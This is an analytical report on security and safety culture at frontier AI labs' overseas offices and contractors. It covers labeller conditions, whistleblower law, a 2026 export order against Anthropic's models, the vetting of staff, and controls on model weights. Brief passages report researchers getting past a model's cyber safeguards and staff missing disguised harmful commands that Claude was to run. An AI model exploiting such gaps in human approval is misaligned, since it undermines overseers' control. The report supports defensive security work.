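Managers in Southern Europe rated incident reporting 1.3 points higher than their staff did, compared with a gap of 0.1 in Northern Europe. A head office that relied on local managers' opinions would have thought the South slightly better than the West, even though operational staff in the South were much less confident that they could safely report a problem.

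Operational staff in every region rated their colleagues' commitment to safety highly, with scores ranging only from 3.87 in the South to 4.31 in the North. The large differences were in how staff viewed management, communication and reporting, which a company can change more easily than national culture.

Reader and colleagues found that safety scores were related to national culture, including how readily people accept hierarchy and how uncomfortable they are with uncertainty. But no single measure of national culture accounted for more than about a fifth of the variation in answers about reporting. One organisation supplied about two-thirds of the operational staff surveyed in the South, so its troubles could explain much of that region's low score.

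The 17 organisations were separate national bodies, each with its own management, so the survey can't show whether norms spread from a parent company to its offices. It also did not include accident figures. In an older study that Reader and colleagues cite, Danish workers on a joint construction project lost time to injuries at four times the rate of Swedish workers. The researchers attributed the gap partly to differences in legislation, job stability, training and attitudes. Denmark and Sweden are both in Northern Europe, the region with the best survey scores, so a lab should be wary of judging an office by its region.

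### Contractors in dangerous industries

Hazardous industries have long used contractors. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people while a contractor's crew was doing maintenance. The economist James Rebitzer later studied the American petrochemical industry and found that contract workers had more accidents than the plants' own employees. He argued that plants held back from training and supervising contract workers because a court might then treat the plant as their employer, with the legal liability that brings.

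Mining shows a similar pattern. Saeher Muzaffar and colleagues reported in 2013 that among workers injured at American mines, the odds that the injury was fatal were nearly three times as high for contractors as for the mine operator's employees. Contractors may do more dangerous jobs. They may also report fewer minor injuries, which would make a larger share of their recorded injuries fatal. Such underreporting would itself be a sign of poor safety culture.

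Regulators have responded by making the company that owns the hazard responsible for checking on its contractors. Since 1992, American rules have required chemical plants to examine a contractor's safety record and tell its workers about known dangers. The IAEA's advisers had similarly said in 1991 that nuclear operators should check that outside organisations were doing their part. Anthropic follows the same principle in its new rule that testing partners must confirm a test environment is sealed.

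### How norms travel

New employees learn what a company really values by watching what experienced people praise, ignore and punish, so an office's founding staff have a lot of influence over what later hires learn. Microsoft sent experienced engineers to Hyderabad when it began work on Windows Vista. Anthropic would find this harder, because most of its employees are recent hires and few have seen the company handle several crises.

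Rotating staff between offices also helps them learn whom to contact at a distant site, which staff at Lucent often didn't know. Someone who has spent three months in San Francisco, for example, knows whom to call about a suspicious result.

Shared incident reviews teach people to recognise a danger before they encounter it themselves. The IAEA's advisers wanted plants to analyse each significant event with the staff involved and pass on lessons from similar plants. Labs can do this within their own offices, but confidentiality makes it harder between companies, as it did when Irregular's customers disclosed their incidents separately.

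An office's authority over releases matters most when safety costs money. If an office can delay a release, its staff have a reason to look for problems, because finding one can affect the release. OpenAI has not said whether anyone in its London office can block a release if staff in San Francisco object.

### What gets in the way at AI contractors

Contractors' staff usually lack all four of these channels. They may also be reluctant to raise concerns because of their pay, because they don't know the client's plans, and because they are easy to replace.

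The IAEA's advisers warned against basing rewards on output alone. Many data workers receive a fixed amount per task, so they lose money if they stop to report a strange result. The sociologist Julián Posada, who discusses Venezuelan data workers in Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, found that they were paid this way. Casilli (2025), *New Report by AFP*, reproduces a news agency's finding that Remotasks, owned by Scale AI, paid about one US cent for tasks that could take hours.

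Hourly pay doesn't solve the problem if the employer sets tight deadlines. *The Guardian* interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates answers from Google's Gemini model, for a 2025 report reprinted in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One said her time limit for reading, checking and rating about 500 words had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Another said a supervisor had told her to "just get the numbers done". She also had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, although she was not an expert on the subject.

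Google's contractors could once skip questions outside their expertise. In December 2024, Google told those working on Gemini to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't. The note still gives some warning that a rater lacked expertise, but the contractors lost a modest version of the right to stop work.

Google told The Guardian that the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and don't directly affect its models. GlobalLogic declined to comment. If Google's account is true, careless or hurried ratings would do limited damage to a model, but they could still mislead Google about how safe the model is.

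A worker for Mercor, which recruits specialists to train AI, said nobody told her whose model she was working on or what the project was for. Managers referred only to "the client", according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article about AI trainers on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One of the GlobalLogic raters also said she wasn't told the purpose of her work. The IAEA's advisers wanted people to understand the consequences of their mistakes, which is difficult if they don't know whether an answer will be used in a joke generator or a medical service.

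Explaining the hazard to workers conflicts with security, since RAND researchers recommend telling people only about their own part of the work. A lab could resolve some of this conflict by explaining the hazard without naming the client. For example, workers can know that they are grading medical advice for the public without knowing which company will use the grades.

When workers get new rules without the reasons for them, they can also think safety standards are falling. In 2025 GlobalLogic gave raters new guidelines that let a model repeat a racial slur the user had typed, though it still couldn't produce one unprompted. One rater thought this loosened the safeguards. Google said its hate speech policy had not changed. Several months earlier, it had published an exception for cases where the public benefit outweighs the harm, such as education or art. Raters who never heard that reasoning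 could easily conclude that management cared less about safety than before.

Contractors who fear losing their work have good reason not to be known as troublemakers. Mercor cancelled the worker's first project within days of her joining it. Like most people in the article, she asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation. At GlobalLogic, workers said the number of raters had fallen from a peak of almost 2,000 specialists to about 1,500 specialists and generalists combined. A Bloomberg report republished by Fortune (2023) had already quoted a contractor working on Bard, Gemini's predecessor, who complained of a "culture of fear" that harmed quality and teamwork.

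Punishment can also lead people to hide mistakes. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do work that was supposed to reflect human judgement. Internal instructions barred reviewers from explaining why they suspected someone, because that would make cheating easier to hide. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

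Mercor has to act against cheating, because answers written by AI defeat the purpose of hiring experts. But immediate removal gives someone who used AI once, under pressure, a strong reason to hide it, and the lab can't discard the affected answers if it doesn't know which they are. The IAEA's advisers accepted discipline for gross negligence and repeated failures, but warned managers not to punish people in ways that encouraged them to hide errors.

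### Sabotage and exhaustion

Another contractor told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. This person had trained models for several AI companies and wanted to sabotage them, but doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others rated the same material.

The doubt is probably justified if saboteurs are rare. Suppose three raters choose between two answers, the majority wins, and honest raters are right 80% of the time. The majority will be right about 90% of the time. If one of the three always picks the worse answer, the figure falls to 64%. But if only 1% of all raters are saboteurs, the project's average accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. Voting offers less protection when everyone is rushed. If an unreasonable deadline cuts each honest rater's accuracy from 80% to 65%, the majority is right only about 72% of the time,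 a far larger drop than the few saboteurs cause.

The example assumes that raters judge independently. GlobalLogic's raters sometimes met to settle disagreements, and one said that the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. A second opinion adds little if one rater can pressure the other into changing it.

Red-teamers face an additional strain because they may spend hours trying to make a model produce something cruel or dangerous. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), by Mary Gray and Jina Suh of Microsoft and others, warns that far too little is known about this work, including who does it and how it affects them. GlobalLogic's raters occasionally had to find questions that would defeat the model. One of them also moderated violent and sexual material that her job description had not mentioned, and said her employer gave her no mental health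 support. Someone who finds the work distressing may avoid the most important questions.

### Is the problem distance or outsourcing?

The accounts from GlobalLogic come mostly from workers in the United States, so distance can't explain them. The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the campaign group TechEquity reached a similar conclusion in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. They surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. The median wage was $15 an hour.

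A union that wants to organise these workers has an interest in showing that they are badly treated, and 160 people are a small part of the workforce. People who contact journalists are also likely to be less happy than their colleagues. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* covers a wider range of countries, with more than 50 interviews and contacts on four continents, and also found employers cutting pay to a minimum. These investigations are better evidence that the problems exist than of how common they are, and none of them compared a contractor's workers with a lab's own employees doing the same job.

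### Who may report a danger?

Legal protection from retaliation can partly offset a worker's weak position, but contractors often lack it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects all employees who report that a company has broken its rules, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk and nobody has broken a rule. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* explains that such a risk must be one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

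Early drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Later amendments removed contractors, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. LawAI says the protections apply only to people whose employment contracts are under California law. A researcher in OpenAI's London office with a contract under English law would therefore have less protection under SB 53 than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

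Excluding contractors leaves a serious gap because they may be the first to see a problem. Irregular's staff, for example, ran the machines that were wrongly connected to the internet. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic work for METR, so SB 53's special protection for warnings about catastrophic risk probably doesn't cover them. Their right to publish without Anthropic's approval partly makes up for this.

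European law gives contractors more protection. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers self-employed people and the staff of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the EU AI Act. A contractor in Dublin may therefore be safer reporting a breach than one in San Francisco. Britain, which is outside the EU, has a separate law that protects employees, agency workers and some contractors who report breaches of the law or dangers to health and safety.

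The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees. In January, the Californian legal publisher CEB (2026) described federal AI proposals as stalled. Even if the bill passed, it might not protect staff overseas, because American courts presume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress says otherwise.

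| | Contractors | Where it applies | What people may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not protected | Employment contracts under California law | Breaches of SB 53; for some employees, catastrophic risks |
| EU directive | Protected, including suppliers' staff | EU countries; doubtful for suppliers' staff elsewhere | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
| British law | Agency workers and some contractors | Mainly people working in Britain | Breaches of the law and dangers to health or safety |
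| Proposed US act | Protected | Probably only the United States | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers and security flaws |

A data labeller in Nairobi benefits least from these protections. The EU directive, as worded, might cover someone who works for a supplier to a Dublin company, but a Kenyan employer could still dismiss that person under Kenyan law. Legal rights also do little for workers who don't know whose model they are training, since they may not know which company or regulator to contact. Even employees whom SB 53 clearly covers could face a long and expensive case, according to Tech Policy Press, which criticises the law's unclear remedies and lack of punitive damages.

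### Could an overseas office be safer?

Overseas offices can also pass safety norms to headquarters. London has Google DeepMind, Britain's AI Security Institute and many researchers who have worked on AI safety for years. When OpenAI hires such people, they may bring higher standards than those of a fast-growing San Francisco office full of newcomers.

Employees in London may also find it easier to object. Someone who falls out with OpenAI there can look for work at DeepMind or the AI Security Institute without leaving the city. An engineer in San Francisco on an H-1B visa has other employers nearby too, but losing the job could mean having to leave the country. Distance can also help, since people who don't socialise with a project's leaders may find it less awkward to criticise it.

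These are reasons to expect good standards in London, but they don't show that London has them. A specialist in AI safety doesn't necessarily follow security rules, and an office of specialists has little influence if headquarters in San Francisco can ignore its warnings. Not every overseas office has these advantages, either. Staff on a small sales team in a city with no other frontier lab would have fewer experts to learn from and fewer employers to move to after a dispute.

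No one appears to have published a comparison of safety attitudes, near-miss reports or blocked releases across a frontier lab's offices. Job advertisements and announcements describe the work the labs want done, and the contractor accounts come from people who are not on the labs' staff. METR may provide the first direct evidence, since Anthropic has agreed to let it interview employees about the evaluation incidents. To do so, it would have to ask employees in offices such as Tokyo and Bengaluru the same questions as those in San Francisco, including whether they had ever noticed something wrong and decided not to mention it.

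## What can the law restrict or enforce when the staff are foreign?

Whistleblower protection depends mainly on where a person works. American export-control law also depends on citizenship, so it can bar a foreign engineer in San Francisco from using a model that a colleague in the same office may use. In June 2026 the US government used this law to restrict access by citizenship in an order against Anthropic that covered people in every country.

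### Exports and deemed exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which civilian goods, software and technical information need an export licence. Emailing a controlled design abroad counts as an export, just as shipping a machine does.

The rules also apply inside the United States. A company that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there makes a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). An engineer who left China and became a British citizen therefore counts as British. The rule does not apply to green-card holders or refugees.

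A similar rule applies abroad. If OpenAI showed controlled code to an Indian citizen in London, this could be a "deemed reexport" to India, although there are exceptions.

A company needs a licence to share material with a foreign employee only if it would need one to send the same material to that person's country. Each application covers one person and includes a CV that explains any gaps. BIS's policy is to approve an application if the employer accepts conditions such as yearly reports and there is no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users.

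No published export category covers model weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the category. BIS formally removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations working on cyber defence.

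Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes this passage. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

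The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. It later tested several of its older models and models from two rivals, and all of them could reproduce the one attack Fable 5 had demonstrated. If that is right, this evidence gave the government little reason to single out Fable 5.

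On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the rule for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

The department lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards for testing.

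### Was the order lawful?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second allows BIS to tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. BIS has used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips.

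The second power fits the order badly, because a risk involving Russian or Chinese military intelligence is an odd reason to require a licence for a Canadian engineer. Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which BIS had used these grounds for a worldwide requirement. The government could argue that Anthropic had no way to tell a Canadian customer from a Russian agent, but that argument would not cover Anthropic's own employees, whose identities it knew.

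Using a model may not be an export at all. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software on a remote server was not an export if they received no code or technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The government might reply that rivals can train their own models on a large number of Fable 5's answers, a method called distillation. But the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it.

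In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Its supporters evidently thought BIS needed the extra authority.

These objections help customers more than staff. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would not affect a customer in Paris, but it would stop foreign employees from handling the weights. So the part of the June order most likely to survive in court is also the part that matters most to a lab's overseas engineers.

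No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. It dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records.

In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed Commerce's letter and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

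Lutnick had also reserved the right to change the requirements again. By September, senators were negotiating a bill that would give the government explicit power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

BIS's new rule in November left it unclear whether labs' foreign staff receive an export when they use a model remotely, such as when a London employee uses one in California. The rule restricts data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows the old exemption for remote use without abolishing it.

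### What a similar order would do to a London training team

If the government sent OpenAI the same letter about a model that its London researchers were helping to train, the effect on each person would depend on their citizenship, location and employer. The table follows the wording of the two June letters and assumes that using a model counts as receiving an export.

| Person | Under the 12 June wording | With the 26 June exemption |
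|---|---|---|
| US citizen in San Francisco | Can continue | Can continue |
| British citizen on a work visa in San Francisco | Needs a licence | Can continue |
| British or Indian citizen in London | Needs a licence | Can continue |
| US citizen in London | Probably needs a licence, because the model goes abroad | Unclear, because the exemption covers "foreign national employees" |
| Foreign employee of a contractor | Needs a licence | Needs a licence unless the contractor is on the approved list |

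The wording's treatment of the American in London is probably an oversight, but a lab's lawyers would have to resolve it before letting that person back in. Its treatment of contractors is a bigger problem, because an outside evaluator might have to stop partway through a test even if its staff had been vetted more thoroughly than the lab's own.

A London team that "owns" components of a model can't simply hand them to colleagues in California within 90 minutes, because the Americans there may not know why an experiment is running or which results to distrust. Many of their colleagues in San Francisco would also lose access. OpenAI could apply for licences, but BIS handles foreign nationals individually. If half of the 30 researchers who worked in London in February were neither British nor American, OpenAI might need 15 separate applications.

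Some work could continue. The June letter covered only two of Anthropic's models, so researchers could have developed methods on an older one. If the courts decided that remote use is not an export, a researcher in London could also keep sending instructions to an American data centre and reading the results, but could not copy the weights to London.

Safety work would stop too. OpenAI wants its London office to work on reliability and alignment, and Rozenshtein warned that a ban could exclude the researchers needed to fix the problem that prompted it. Google DeepMind would be affected more, because such an order against a Gemini model would lock out most of the staff at its headquarters.

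Moving a foreign engineer from California to London offers no escape, because the June order applied "wherever located".

### Technology control plans

Chipmakers, aircraft manufacturers and universities have employed foreigners under the deemed-export rule for decades. They use technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* lists six elements of such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

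Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes adapting these plans to AI labs. A conventional plan tracks who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file, so a lab would also log employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs.

Evaluators would need particular attention because testing whether a model can help design a biological weapon may give them controlled information if the model succeeds. This could happen even without an order against the model, including at a contractor. If Irregular's staff in Israel ran such a test for an American lab, the model's answers might be exports to Israel.

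Under the proposal, the lab would vet employees more closely the more access they have. It would check most employees' immigration status and compare their names with government lists of restricted people. For those who use unreleased models or run biological and cyber evaluations, it would also look at "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with officials. It would review the few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards much as the US government reviews people for a security clearance, covering foreign influence and money problems, and would keep checking them after they were hired. The SL5 draft grades jobs in a similar way.

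Such a review might have caught Linwei Ding, given his long stays and business in China. It would have helped less with Xuechen Li, because his alleged leak followed a job offer from OpenAI. A rule based only on nationality would have missed Ana Montes, the American who spied for Cuba.

California law limits how secretly a lab can investigate someone. A lab that hires an outside firm for an investigative report on a job applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy. These rules protect applicants from false accusations they would otherwise never see. But Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that nobody should show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Moving the job to London would not remove this problem, because British staff have a general right, with exceptions,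 to see personal data that an employer holds on them.

The US government could help by keeping the sensitive evidence to itself and giving the lab only a recommendation. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, so officials could meet the deadline without offering it, and the memorandum gives companies no right to demand it. American agencies would probably know much less about a British applicant in London than about an American in California, unless Britain shared its records.

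Vetting doesn't remove the need for licences. BIS lets companies release some technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but it has no comparable exception for China. Separate US weapons rules set a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that labs may have to exclude Chinese nationals from certain weapons-related evaluations, but not from models generally.

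### Should labs limit foreign staff?

The case for limits is that some governments coerce people, and a lab may be poor at judging which employees are exposed to that pressure. A citizenship rule is crude, but it is quick to apply and hard for a persuasive candidate to talk their way around. Just Security reports that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models before the industry objected.

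The labs depend on foreign researchers. In July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to research cited by Just Security. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born and argue that a ban would lock out most of the labs' engineers.

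That goes too far, because many foreign-born engineers are now American citizens or green card holders, whom export law doesn't treat as foreign. The labs don't publish how many of their engineers it does treat as foreign. But even a much smaller group could include the people who understand a crucial system best, and researchers who expect sudden exclusion may choose an employer elsewhere. China is actively recruiting them. Graylin and Rosenwasser offer more evidence that the labs need foreign researchers than that restrictions have already driven them away. Such departures would take longer than 18 days to show.

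The earlier risk calculation helps compare a ban with tighter access. Suppose 200 people can copy a model's weights and half of them are foreign. Suppose also that each foreign person has a 0.2% chance of stealing the weights in a year, four times the 0.05% chance for each of the others, although no one has shown such a difference.

| Illustrative policy | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
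|---|---|
| All 200 keep access | 22% |
| Americans replace all 100 foreigners | 10% |
| The lab halves access in both groups | 12% |

Removing access that people don't need reduces the risk of theft nearly as much as banning foreign staff, even under an assumption that favours a ban, and it lets the lab keep its foreign researchers. If foreigners are no more likely to steal than other staff, replacing them doesn't reduce the risk, but halving the number of people with access still halves it. The best case for considering foreign ties is therefore when the lab chooses who fills the few remaining positions with access to the weights, and an individual review can guide that choice better than a check of nationality.

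### What the host government can demand

Another government can also question the staff of an overseas office and search its computers. Britain and India are both democracies with close ties to the United States, but their powers to do this differ.

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can authorise the intelligence agencies to hack equipment to obtain information, including for national security. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must normally approve the warrant. Ministers can also secretly order telecommunications companies to keep the ability to remove encryption that the companies themselves have applied. In early 2025, Britain reportedly gave Apple such an order covering its encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew the feature from British users.

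The act's definition of a telecommunications operator might be broad enough to cover a company with a chat service. No public case appears to have tested whether ministers could use these orders to obtain model weights. Another British law, from 2000, lets the authorities demand the key to encrypted data they have lawfully obtained. In a national-security case, refusing can lead to up to five years in prison. But a London researcher who has never had the key can't hand it over.

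India's powers are easier to apply to weights. Under section 69 of its Information Technology Act, the government can order the decryption of any information stored on a computer, for reasons that include defence, public order and the investigation of any offence. Senior officials can approve the order without a judge. Anyone in charge of the computer must help, and refusal carries up to seven years in prison. Read literally, the section covers the copies of Claude's weights on rented machines in India, and the people who receive the order might work for Amazon.

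There is no sign that India has sought Claude's weights, or that Britain has sought any lab's. Both want American labs to invest, and seizing weights would discourage other labs. But a government can pressure local staff over decisions they don't control. In May 2021, Delhi police visited Twitter's offices after the company labelled a ruling-party politician's post as manipulated media. An engineer in Bengaluru could face similar pressure even without access to weights.

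### Suing or prosecuting a thief abroad

A lab can sue in Britain or India. British courts can order a former employee to stop using a trade secret and, in serious cases, allow the employer's lawyers to search for copies. India had no trade-secrets statute when its Law Commission recommended one in 2024, and its courts had protected secrets by enforcing contracts and the general duty to keep a confidence.

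| | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a secret order for data | Minister and judicial commissioner | Senior officials |
| Basis for suing a thief | Trade-secrets regulations, contract and duty of confidence | Contract and duty of confidence |
| Crime if no foreign state is involved | No general offence of stealing trade secrets; fraud or computer-misuse law may apply | Dishonestly copying computer data, up to three years |
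| Contract terms against joining a rival | Courts have enforced reasonable ones | Generally void once the job ends |

Under Britain's National Security Act 2023, taking trade secrets for a foreign power is punishable by up to 14 years in prison. British prosecutors who cannot prove the link to a foreign power have no ordinary offence of trade-secret theft to fall back on. This would have mattered in Ding's case, where the US convictions for ordinary trade-secret theft stood after the espionage counts failed, because British prosecutors would have faced a similar difficulty in proving that link.

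India's law looks stronger on paper here, because dishonestly copying data is a crime regardless of who benefits. Indian courts are slow, but police can act quickly when they choose to, as they did in arresting the former Coinbase agent in Hyderabad. Contract terms that stop departing staff from joining rivals are generally void in India, as they are in California. A lab may therefore have more power to delay a departing researcher in London than one in San Francisco.

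American trade-secret law can also apply to conduct abroad if the thief is a US citizen, green-card holder or American company, or if someone carried out part of the scheme in the United States. Suppose a British researcher in London copies OpenAI's training code from a server in California and takes it to a British startup. American prosecutors could argue that copying from that server was an act in the United States, but they would still have to get the researcher to America. Extradition from Britain or India generally requires the conduct to be a serious crime there and in the United States, so in the British case prosecutors would probably have to rely on fraud or computer misuse.

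Motorola's dispute with Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, shows that a company can win damages in American courts over secrets taken by staff abroad. In 2008 Hytera hired three engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who downloaded thousands of confidential documents before they left. In 2020 an American jury awarded Motorola about $765 million, which the trial judge later reduced. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that American trade-secret law could apply to Hytera's sales in other countries, because it had promoted the radios at trade shows in the United States. Hytera pleaded guilty to a related criminal charge in January 2025.

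That appeal ruling came 16 years after the engineers changed jobs. A court can still award money after that long, but a stolen training method would have lost its value long before then.

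## Which controls work when people and models are in different countries?

A court can award damages for a stolen training method but can't make a rival forget it, so labs rely mainly on controls that limit what people can reach, copy or send. The most detailed public descriptions of these controls come from the labs. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers the measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, including more than 100 new security controls. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) covers the computers the company uses to train models. Both companies hired outsiders to try to break in, but neither description includes the results.

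### Keeping the weights on home servers

A researcher in London can run most experiments on computers in California without copying the model weights. How well this protects the weights depends on the interface. An interface that accepts only certain commands and returns only certain kinds of results leaves few ways to steal the weights. A command line on the machine that stores them is far more dangerous, even though the weights are still in California.

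Both labs have built parts of such a system. OpenAI uses private network links to make its stored weights less exposed to the internet. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed technical blocks that stop anyone writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights, so a stolen login should be useless on the thief's own computer. Sensitive operations also fail if the request comes from an unapproved network. Anthropic did not say whether the networks in its overseas offices are approved.

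If the weights never leave California, border officials who seize a researcher's laptop won't find them, and neither will police who search the London office. But the researcher still learns what the experiments showed and can still misuse the model, and the people who run the Californian servers can steal the weights as easily as before.

A lab that serves customers from computers abroad has to put model weights on them, as Anthropic does in India. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes the company's warning that its exposure grows as it adds computers from providers whose security varies. One way to limit that exposure is to send only some models abroad. In its security plan for OpenAI for Countries, a programme for building AI infrastructure with other governments, OpenAI accepts that some advanced models may be too risky for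 certain locations. A lab could serve an older model from a foreign data centre and keep its newest one at home, though distant customers would then get slower responses from the newest model.

### Expiring permissions and second approvals

Least privilege means giving each person only the access a task needs, and only for as long as necessary. OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to do this. Staff request access to a particular resource, and the permission lapses after a set period unless someone renews it. People tend to ask for broad permissions when they can't find the right narrow one, so OpenAI had GPT-4 suggest more specific roles, with humans checking its suggestions.

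Suppose 200 people each need access to the weights on five of the year's 250 working days. If their permissions are permanent, an attacker who steals any one person's login can use it on any day. If permissions expire after each day's work, only about four people have access on a typical day, and a login stolen at random fails 98% of the time. Expiry does much less to stop the 200 people themselves, because a dishonest engineer can wait for a day when the job requires access or invent a reason to ask for it.

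Requiring a second person's approval is meant to guard against that engineer. At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's authorisation, and the permission then expires. OpenAI also requires several people to approve access to stored research weights. Even so, from April 2026 Anthropic cut the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data.

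People can start approving requests out of habit. Anthropic's staff often have to approve commands before Claude runs them on their computers, and the company concluded in February that staff could miss even simple attempts to disguise a harmful command. Almost every command was harmless, so people had stopped looking closely. Requests for model weights are rarer and more serious, but approvers could grow careless about them too if they saw several a day.

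Time zones make second approvals harder for an overseas office. London is eight hours ahead of San Francisco, so the London office closes about when the Californian one opens. The lab can make researchers wait overnight, pay someone in California to work nights, or appoint approvers at another European office. OpenAI could use approvers in Dublin, which shares London's time zone, but a customer engineer there might understand a training request as poorly as Microsoft's escorts understood the repairs they supervised.

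### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights, which works because the weights take up so much space. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills eight trillion bits. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy that model and some smaller files at two network speeds.

| Illustrative file | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
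|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights, one byte each | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| The same weights, compressed to half a byte each | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| A one-megabyte design document | Less than a hundredth of a second | 8 seconds |

At the slower speed, the lab has three months to notice someone stealing the weights but only eight seconds to notice someone stealing the document. The limit therefore protects weights but does little to protect insights. A researcher sending one document also appears to be doing ordinary work.

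The three months needed to copy the uncompressed weights at one megabit per second help only if the lab notices the copying before it finishes. xAI took 17 days to find the transfer it accuses Xuechen Li of making. In that time, a thief copying at that rate would have had 18% of the weights. Google took 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first upload, long enough to copy the weights six times.

The limit also has to apply to the whole data centre. If each of 100 machines may send one megabit per second, a thief who uses them all needs only 22 hours. The limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, so it protects less in a rented data centre where another company controls physical access.

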